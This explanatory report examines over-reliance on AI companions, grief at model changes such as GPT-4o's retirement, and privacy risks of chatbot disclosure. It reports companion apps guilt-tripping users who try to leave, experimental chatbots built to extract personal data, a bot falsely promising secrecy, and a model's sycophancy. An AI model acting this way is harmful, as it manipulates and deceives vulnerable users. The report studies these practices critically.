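The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations. In one, a user asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Behaviours closer to the definition were rare, so the 63.2% figure is not the share of users who were over-reliant. Users claimed an exclusive bond in five conversations, said they had no need to talk to others in five, and returned compulsively in one. As in OpenAI's data, a few people accounted for most of the total, with five conversations containing 61% of all the turns with such behaviours.

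The harms ranged from passing upset to a divorce. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. A woman was sad that she was confiding in an AI because she felt she had no one else. She later told it she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly. Other harms had less to do with attachment: one user despaired after the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one.

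Negative emotions and dependency were the most common harms, and they often occurred alongside the five most frequent behaviours. This overlap is partly because the classification scheme counts emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm. More usefully, Nguyen and colleagues found that the behaviours mattered most in combination, for example when a user who deferred to the AI's judgement was also distressed and had little other support.

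The sample is small and self-selected. Of 303 people in the earlier project, 167 agreed to share their conversations, and some of those supplied only screenshots, which the researchers could not use. People with embarrassing or distressing chats may have kept them private, which would make harm look rarer than it is, or people with strong bonds may have been more willing to contribute. Half of the 63 histories with usable dates covered no more than about two and a half hours, so the study provides little evidence of how over-reliance grows.

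### Can a program recognise the signs?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, so that they could run them on their own computers without sending intimate chats to a company. One of their measures was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged turns that show the behaviour, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. The researchers considered a score of at least 0.70 satisfactory if the average of that score and the equivalent score for turns without the behaviour was at least 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met both conditions. The researchers reported the best of many combinations tested on the same conversations, so scores on new conversations would probably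 be lower.

The models caught no cases of the other two behaviours, which were compulsive return and saying that one no longer needs to talk to others. These come closest to the "compulsive" and "exclusive" parts of the definition. There were only six instances of the two combined, which is very little to test on. Compulsion is also hard to see in a transcript, where a message sent at three in the morning for the fifth night running may look ordinary.

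The test was also easier than real use, because a fifth of the turns in each test set showed the behaviour, while real users claimed an exclusive bond in only about one turn in 800. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on the test sets would wrongly flag 2.5% of ordinary turns. In 8,000 real turns, it would catch nine of the ten exclusive claims but also raise about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on patterns that recur over time, starting with mild responses.

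### Do companions make people less lonely?

The strongest evidence that AI companions help concerns how people feel soon after a chat. In a series of experiments described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. The survey would mostly have missed people who had tried Replika and found it useless.

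Comparisons over several weeks are less favourable. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal. One of the researchers told 404 Media that a chatbot might have been especially useful to new students. But new students are also surrounded by possible friends, so the result may not apply to people who have nobody to text, such as some housebound older people.

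The student trial showed neither benefit nor harm, but a larger experiment suggests harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers in the CESifo economics network followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. They found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier, even if the conversations feel good.

Loneliness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. Hedrih (2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries every three months for a year. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots, and using them for company seemed to make the loneliness worse over time. Following the same people makes it easier to see which change came first, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still cause both.

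*People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that found lower well-being among Character.AI users who chatted often, disclosed more and had little human contact. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes from this that confiding in an AI has the opposite effect from confiding in a person. The finding is a correlation, so it can't support that conclusion. It could also arise because people who feel worse have more to confide, and those without friends have fewer people to tell.

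These results don't really contradict each other. A chat can make an evening more bearable without giving anyone a friend, and the short experiments mostly measured that short-term relief. Whether the relief does harm probably depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If Nadia would have called her sister, the chat replaced that call, but she lost nothing if she would just have lain awake.

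### Is it attachment or addiction?

Psychologists define "attachment" and "addiction" more strictly than most writing about chatbots does. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, gains the confidence to explore the world from them, and suffers when separated from them. A person with a behavioural addiction loses control of a habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite harm; frequent use alone is not enough.

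The clinical psychologist Onour Impram and colleagues applied these standards to 12 earlier studies of social robots and chatbots. In their review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, they concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these products, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. According to Dolan, they also found that researchers often used "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for different experiences and treated very different technologies as if they were the same.

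Impram and colleagues lost the records of their original search and describe their set of studies as incomplete. Their review covers work only up to 2025, so it leaves out much of the evidence above. The lack of proof in its 12 studies also doesn't show that nobody is truly attached, since few of them may have measured all four functions. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes, which looks much like the distress of separation.

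Other researchers are more willing to call it addiction. Neuroscience News describes research on users who reported withdrawal, physical stress and disrupted lives, and calls it the first strong case for chatbot addiction as a distinct condition. It also notes that the condition is not an official diagnosis. These reports show that some users are in serious trouble, but not how many, or whether they have a new disorder or a known one, such as depression, that is appearing in a new setting.

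For most practical purposes, the dispute doesn't need to be settled, because a user who has stopped seeing her friends and wishes she hadn't is being harmed whether or not her bond meets all four conditions. The stricter definitions are still useful because they keep companies and clinicians from treating affection for a chatbot as an illness.

### Apps that discourage users from leaving

A user may also stay because the product makes it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app responded with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

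The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After people said they were leaving, manipulative replies increased their engagement by as much as 14 times compared with a plain goodbye. People seldom say much after goodbye, so a large multiple can mean only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

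Continuing to chat after saying goodbye is poor evidence of attachment, because a new user may do it out of irritation. Guilt is likely to be even more effective at keeping users in the conversation if they are already attached.

### Telling harmless attachment from harmful attachment

Several obvious signs turn out to be weak. Affection and personal disclosure are common among people who come to no visible harm. Heavy use goes with worse outcomes on average, but it can't distinguish a lonely person who is being helped from one who is getting worse. The better markers concern control, other people and judgement:

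| Marker | Probably harmless | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The user can skip a day or stop when she wants to | She tries to cut down and fails, or loses sleep or work to it |
| Other people | She talks to the AI as well as to friends and family | She talks to it instead, and contact with them is shrinking |
| Judgement | She uses it to think a problem through | She repeatedly lets it decide what she should feel or do |
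| Interruption | She is annoyed when it is unavailable | She is distressed for a long time and has nowhere else to turn |

Replacement of other people is probably the most useful of the four, because it is harmful in itself and makes the others worse. A user with no one else to ask has more reason to defer to the AI and more to lose when it changes. Replacement also seems less common than public debate suggests, at least among young people. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also got help from friends, family or professionals (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*).

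No one has yet shown that these markers predict later harm. They are based on the definitions, on conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues saw the behaviours and harms together, and on correlations with heavy use. A single sign means little, since a person going through a divorce may cancel plans, sleep badly and ask everyone she knows what to do. Several signs that grow together over weeks are better grounds for concern. Some signs appear only outside the chat. Nadia's conversations in April would have looked much the same whether or not she was still ringing her sister on Sundays.

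## What happens to attached users when a product changes or closes?

Suppose the company behind Nadia's chatbot replaces its model in July with one that scores higher on tests of law and mathematics. The new model is more likely to get a notice period right. Its replies are also shorter and brisker, with no questions about her sister. Her letters improve, but in the evenings she feels as if she is talking to a stranger.

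The personality a user knows comes from the model, the company's settings and what the memory feature has stored about the user, all of which the company controls. Keeping the stored memories may not be enough to preserve that personality, because they record what the user said and not how the old model would have answered. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user who said "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" about a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

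*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts and found that many writers instead thought of their companion as separate from the model it ran on. Some described moving it to another app. For them, an update could trap or damage the companion without ending it.

An update can feel like a loss to users even when it improves the product. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and say how much they would mourn their old companion, on a 100-point scale. The average was 14 if the update changed nothing and 21 if the companion became better at understanding language. It was 40 if the companion's new abilities let it talk to thousands of people at once and fall in love with hundreds of them. People in that last group still agreed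 that the app had technically improved.

### GPT-4o, from replacement to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025 GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but some users complained that they had no warning that GPT-4o would be removed.

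Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says this happened within 24 hours, while Lai says within days. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the product could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Attached users were especially likely to have such conversations.

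OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the change on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that users could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If the figure includes free users, who could not choose the model, the share among subscribers was higher.

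OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. However, Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024, so even a user who could use the API might not find the companion she remembered.

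### What the protesters wanted

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the switch. Of the 74 in Japanese, 58 (78%) expressed emotional attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 in English (38%). English speakers more often joked, insulted the company or criticised how it had behaved. Naito attributes the gap to Japanese culture placing more weight on relationships, but didn't test that explanation. More than 90% of the posts came from X, where posting habits may differ between the two languages. Naito labelled the posts with help from an AI model, and their labels differed on 27 posts. Sarcasm and memes caused many of the differences in English.

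Some users also objected to losing GPT-4o because they depended on it for work. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found attachment in about 27% and work dependence in about 13%, with 6% showing both. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow".

Many protesters also objected to having no say. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 27,560 made a specific demand:

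| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Fairer transitions, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, such as releasing the model for people to run themselves | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

A post could make more than one demand. Wu used GPT-4o mini to label the posts and has not finished checking its labels against human judgement, so the small differences mean little. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which can't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

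The switch also showed some people how much they depended on the product. One user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said of her emotional dependence on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am."

### Were the later models less empathetic?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. The researchers ran each script five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

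| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Chance could explain the differences in empathy, but not those in the other two rows. The newer models detected danger more reliably but were more likely to give advice best left to a professional. Some gaps in individual scripts were much larger than the average gaps. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

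Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. Their test can't establish this, partly because it gave every model the same short instruction and no memory of earlier conversations, which left out most of what makes a companion familiar. It also did not score flattery. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor, and some users may have missed the flattery. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model in its family. The judge is a product of Michael Keeman's company, and no clinicians checked its scores. Users could be right that they had lost something they valued, even if the empathy scores had not changed.

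### Replika, Soulmate and the evidence of grief

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators of Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

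De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal. The share of posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems rose about fivefold, from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721). The researchers also read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad, and found that 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the writer's Replika.

A newer study by De Freitas's team, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared this update with the arrival of GPT-5. It covered 54,861 posts from forums about the two products, in the 30 days before and after each change. Boles gives the main results in the Harvard Gazette:

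| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that, among both Replika and ChatGPT users, signs of poor mental health and a wish to have the earlier version back were more common in people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to. Replika users reacted more strongly, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But the product changes also differed, since Replika's companions began refusing sexual interactions with users, while ChatGPT changed mostly in manner.

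The posts can't show how many users suffered. De Freitas notes that words such as "depressed" are not diagnoses and that people who post on these forums are probably heavier users than most. In the earlier study, daily posts about Replika quadrupled after the update, so part of the rise in negative posts may come from people who joined the discussion only to complain.

Some evidence suggests that users feel more than ordinary annoyance at losing a product. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app, and both ratings averaged 75 out of 100. Their ratings of how much they would mourn averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These were predictions, and the users came from Replika's official communities, where the company's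 chief executive had helped to post the survey.

A closure, unlike an update, leaves users with nothing to talk to. When the companion app Soulmate shut down later in 2023, some users held digital funerals. Banks (2024), whose study Lai summarises, found that users saw the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought the companion's persona could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for it as dead.

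### Keeping the old model or removing it

A company that keeps an old model running lets existing bonds deepen and new ones form. It also leaves users exposed to the model's faults, which for GPT-4o included flattery and, in Keeman and Keeman's test, missing signs of crisis. Naito argues that attachment then makes every later change harder, including changes for safety. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the company may have wanted to reduce some of what users mourned.

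Removing the model causes immediate distress to users, some of whom are already vulnerable, and can also take away real help. De Freitas told the Gazette that attachment is risky because it leaves users exposed to whatever the company does next.

Waiting for attached users to lose interest works only if new ones don't replace them. Suppose 100,000 people are attached to an old model and a tenth of them lose interest each month. If the company closes the model to newcomers, about 53,000 are left after six months and 28,000 after a year. If 10,000 new people become attached each month, the total stays at 100,000. Replika let only people who had joined before the update go back, which kept newcomers out. Limiting a model to paying subscribers doesn't have this effect, because new subscribers can become attached too. Those who remain longest are also likely to be the most attached, so the last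 removal may be the hardest even though it affects fewer people.

### Ways of managing the change

| Practice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | OpenAI's 15 days in early 2026 | #keep4o posts still reached their peak around the retirement |
| A period with both models | GPT-4o alongside its successors for about six months | Most users moved on, but the effect on distress is unclear |
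| An option to return | Replika in March 2023 | Reduced expected mourning in an experiment |
| Export of chats and persona | Users carrying a companion to another app | Users report both successes and failures |
| Adjustable tone in the new model | ChatGPT's warmth settings | OpenAI's notice gives no results for attached users |

The clearest experimental evidence concerns the option to return. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. They then rated how much they would mourn, out of 100:

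| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |

The option to go back to the old companion reduced the mourning caused by the cold update by less than a third. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Participants reacted only once, to an imagined update, so the experiment can't show how people feel after months of going back to an old companion.

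Poonsiriwong and colleagues give a reason for caution about that. In the posts they read, people who thought a change was reversible often tried repeatedly to repair the companion. One user kept loading old conversations into a new chatbot until it failed again, and wrote, "I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who thought the loss was final were more inclined to look back on the relationship and move on, and those who had ended it themselves seemed to find closure more easily. This pattern may partly reflect who posts, since people seeking help with a repair often have more reason to write than people who have moved on.

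Letting users export their conversations carries a similar risk, because a copy that one person would treat as a keepsake might lead another to keep trying to restore the companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people responding to updates by writing instructions for how their ChatGPT companion should behave or by moving it to another platform. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied, some members said they had transferred a companion successfully, while others thought it almost impossible.

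A fixed end date would reduce the uncertainty while still giving people time. Naito recommends a short overlap between models that is open to everyone, with a clear schedule. OpenAI does something similar for organisations. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers them older models for a limited transition period while they finish projects. Individual subscribers had about six months with GPT-4o after its return, but they learned the end date only in the last two weeks. If they had known it in August, they could have used the time to say goodbye or to rely more on other people, though some might have dreaded the date for longer.

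Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that AI companions have a planned ending from the start. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which suggests it won't last. When the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to end the relationship and reviews what she has learned. A company that earns money from subscriptions has little incentive to build this.

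A company that is closing down, as Soulmate's was, can't keep giving users access unless someone else takes over the service. It can still give notice, let users export their conversations and provide some kind of farewell, but it has to prepare these while it has the staff and money.

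## Why do people tell AI products so much, and what happens to it?

A company that changes or closes a product also holds everything users have told that product. By June, Nadia's account contains details of her marriage, medication and debts, and of several tenants' private affairs. She typed all this a few lines at a time and never decided to compile it.

### Why users say so much

People may confide in a chatbot because it shows no shock and doesn't know their friends, while a friend might think less of them or repeat what they said. One student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described typing long messages to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend".

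Chatbots also often respond to something private with a question or a suggestion, which invites the user to say more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Many of those suggestions probably had nothing to do with private matters, but over the same period participants also disclosed personal data more often and disclosed more kinds of it. Everyone in the study had at least 100 conversations, so occasional users may disclose less.

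Useful advice also requires detail. A chatbot can't work out a notice period without knowing the kind of tenancy. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, users often left out symptoms that the models needed. Users who notice that the advice depends on detail learn to tell the product more.

Finally, a chat looks private because the user sees a text box and no audience. Some chatbots have also promised secrecy. A Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist told two American consumer groups testing it that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", as Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

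According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), users share sensitive information with chatbots although they say they are unsure how secure their chats are. Even people who consider privacy important often reveal such details indirectly.

### Chatbots built to extract information

A chatbot's design can change how much people reveal. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that ran on one of three open models, with one of four sets of instructions:

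- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions about personal information.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal information at every turn.
- The "user-benefit" chatbot answered the person's request first and then asked.
- The "reciprocal" chatbot also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and gave assurances of confidentiality.

All three chatbots that sought personal information got significantly more of it than the ordinary one. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, but people found them intrusive and often lied to them. The researchers could prove that 40 participants had given false details, of whom 33 had talked to one of those two chatbots and only four to the reciprocal one. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than the other two, but it alarmed people less, and they trusted it as much as the ordinary one. A company that wanted accurate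 profiles might therefore do best with the reciprocal chatbot.

More than 90% of people who talked to one of the three chatbots designed to extract personal information disclosed some, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form offering a more personalised chat in return. The comparison is a little uneven, because the form requested everything before people got anything back. Most of what people revealed was also fairly harmless, most commonly their age, hobbies and country. But the study took only about 20 minutes, and the participants had no history with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a product for months may be much less guarded.

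### How much personal information real chats contain

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Jobs and education made up a quarter of these, followed by habits and lifestyle (19%) and mood or state of mind (12%).

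In this sample, people disclosed at a fairly steady rate from message to message. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52% of their personal messages. Karnam and colleagues measured change by date instead, and part of the growth they found may come from people using ChatGPT for more subjects. Even at a steady rate, personal messages accumulate. Someone who sends ten messages a day, a third of them personal, adds about 1,200 personal messages a year.

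### Why filters miss intimate stories

Companies and researchers often try to make conversations safe to share by removing names, addresses and numbers. Such formal identifiers accounted for only 2% of the personal messages that Zaman and Garimella found. The pattern is similar for health information. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier found personal health information in 38,165 of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations, or 21%, using a broad definition that included general background and wellness. Only 632 of those conversations, about one in sixty, contained a direct clinical identifier such as a patient number. Another 8.6% or so named a hospital or doctor, which a filter for names might catch.

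Suppose Nadia types, "Since he moved out I've stopped taking my tablets, and my sister thinks I'm fine." A filter that looks for names and numbers would not remove anything from this sentence. Her sister would recognise her at once, especially if she also saw a message about the flats Nadia manages.

Standard tools are poor even at detecting revealing details. Zhan and colleagues measured how well Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool, agreed with a researcher's labels, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Presidio scored 0.32, while a language model trained to extract information scored 0.82. Even with a better detector, it is hard to choose what to remove, because removing every revealing detail from Nadia's message would leave almost nothing.

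Even after filtering, messages can also reveal things the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, religion or similar traits, then asked a language model to guess the country, gender and age group of each of 1,057 users. It named the right country for about 81% of them, whereas always guessing India would have been right for 43%. The country result is weaker than it looks, because Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese and it is unclear whether place names had been removed. On gender the model was right about 76% of the time, but always guessing "man" would have been right 66% of the time. It misclassified half of the women as men and put nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Users can be harmed by wrong guesses as well as right ones, for example if an advertiser acts on them.

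### Where one disclosure can go

The company stores Nadia's sentence about her tablets on its servers with her account. If she deletes the chat, it disappears from her screen at once but may stay on the servers for weeks. By then, the memory feature may also have saved a note that she has stopped her medication. That note can remain after she deletes the chat and affect a reply months later, perhaps while a colleague is looking at her screen.

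A classifier may also flag the message as a possible sign of danger, and a staff member or contractor may then read it. These checks can help someone in a crisis, but they create new records about her. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

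Depending on the product and her settings, the company may use the conversation to train later models. Zhan and colleagues cite research in which an early model, GPT-2, reproduced private names and phone numbers from its training data. A single sentence in a vast collection is much less likely to reappear word for word. But deleting the sentence from the database after training doesn't remove its influence on the model.

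Connected accounts give the product more information than the user types. If Nadia links the agency's email, the product can read messages from tenants who never agreed to this. An agent that writes her emails could also include something from an evening chat in one to a landlord.

Courts can demand conversations too, and those with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or solicitor. If Nadia divorced, her husband's lawyers might ask for hers. A lawsuit can also affect users who have nothing to do with it. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted and had good reason to think were gone. The order's main requirement lasted until September.

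### Shared chats in search results

Users can also publish their conversations by mistake. In 2025 ChatGPT let people create a link to a conversation, for example to show a friend. They could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", and smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches. In late July the magazine *Fast Company* reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some of them about mental health, relationships and other private matters.

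The links did not show the user's account name, but some people had put names and other identifying details in their chats. OpenAI removed the option within about a day, calling it a short-lived experiment and saying the option had given people too many chances to share things by accident. It also worked with search engines to remove the results, but this could not delete copies that others had already saved. 404 Media reported in August that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

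Everyone whose chat appeared this way had agreed in a narrow sense, by ticking a box, but someone sending a link to one friend may tick "discoverable" thinking it will help the friend open the page. The link also covered the whole conversation, so if Nadia had shared a draft letter from the bottom of a long chat, the reader could have scrolled up and read what she had written about her marriage.

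### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its assets included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Users had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address.

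Character.AI's privacy policy told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". In court, the company argued that the same policy already allowed user data to be transferred with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Both statements can be true if a policy treats selling a company separately from selling data, but few users would guess that from the first statement. The federal official who oversees bankruptcies, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

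In mid-November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as its lead bidder, one day after the bidder was incorporated. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, backed the bidder, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They complained that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data again. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

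Smirks and Pangs won the auction, and one important term of the sale had changed. The table compares the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), with the attorneys general's account of the proposed sale and with the signed November contract, as described in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

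| | Before the auction | Announced on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million in cash and other consideration |
| Adults' data | Moves to the buyer without further consent | Moves with the platform, so that users keep their accounts, characters and chats |
| Minors' data | Included in the sale | No accounts of under-18s, or data associated with them |
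| Privacy after the sale | No commitment by the buyer in the contract | Buyer "committed" to Character.AI's existing standards |

The sale still needed the court's approval. A hearing was set for 7 and 8 December, and completion was expected around the end of the month.

Excluding minors helps, but it depends on the company knowing who they are. Some children will have given a false age. Others have since turned 18, and the announcement doesn't make clear what happens to chats they wrote at 15. There may be many such chats, since Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in 2025, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the attorneys general had specifically objected to selling chats users wrote as minors. The buyer also gets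 the AI models. Jones argues that the court should first establish how the company built them and whether it had the right to use the data.

For adults, the company can reasonably argue that deleting every chat would protect privacy but also take companions away from people who might grieve for them, as Soulmate's users did. It could instead have let each user choose whether to transfer, export or delete their history, though that would have been slower and might have lowered the price.

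### When disclosure is worth the risk

People often talk to a chatbot in order to disclose something. A person who tells a chatbot about an eating disorder may be saying it for the first time, and may find it easier to tell a doctor afterwards. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon paper on Character.AI users, cites a large body of research that links self-disclosure to better well-being. But much of that research concerns disclosure between people, and among the Character.AI users in the paper, more self-disclosure was correlated with lower well-being.

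Telling a product less can also be dangerous. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, the crucial fact was that a patient had skipped his insulin. A sensible user therefore gives the details that could change the answer and leaves out the rest. Nadia's chatbot needs the kind of tenancy and its start date, but not the tenant's name.

The benefit of a disclosure usually comes at once, while the risk lasts as long as the record:

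chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years kept

Suppose, for illustration, that a stored message has a 1% chance of being exposed each year. A message kept for 30 days then has about a 0.08% chance of exposure, and one kept for ten years has nearly a 10% chance. Prompt deletion can therefore greatly reduce the risk a user takes for the same benefit.

To make an informed choice, a user needs to know who can read her message, how long the company keeps it, whether the company will use it to train models or guide advertising, and what happens to it if the company is sold. The company needs to tell her this in a sentence or two before she types something private, since hardly anyone remembers a policy accepted months earlier. She also needs a real alternative, such as a temporary chat that the product doesn't save to memory. Even then, Nadia has no right to consent for her husband, her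 sister or her tenants, whose affairs are also in the file.

A product team can look for signs that users misunderstand who can see their words:

- Users write "this is just between us" or ask the chatbot to keep a secret.
- They paste in passwords. Account credentials made up 1.9% of the personal messages in Zaman and Garimella's sample.
- They complain or seem startled when the product mentions something from an old chat.
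- They cancel a shared link soon after creating it, or make a conversation about their health public and send it to only one person.
- In a short survey, they give the wrong answer when asked who can read their chats.

The survey question is the most direct test, because the other signs have innocent explanations. A user who asks whether anyone can read her messages may be more careful than one who never asks, and someone may cancel a link because her friend has finished reading. A sudden rise in cancellations after a redesign of the sharing screen would be harder to explain that way.

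## Why do conversations, products and users recover badly after an error?

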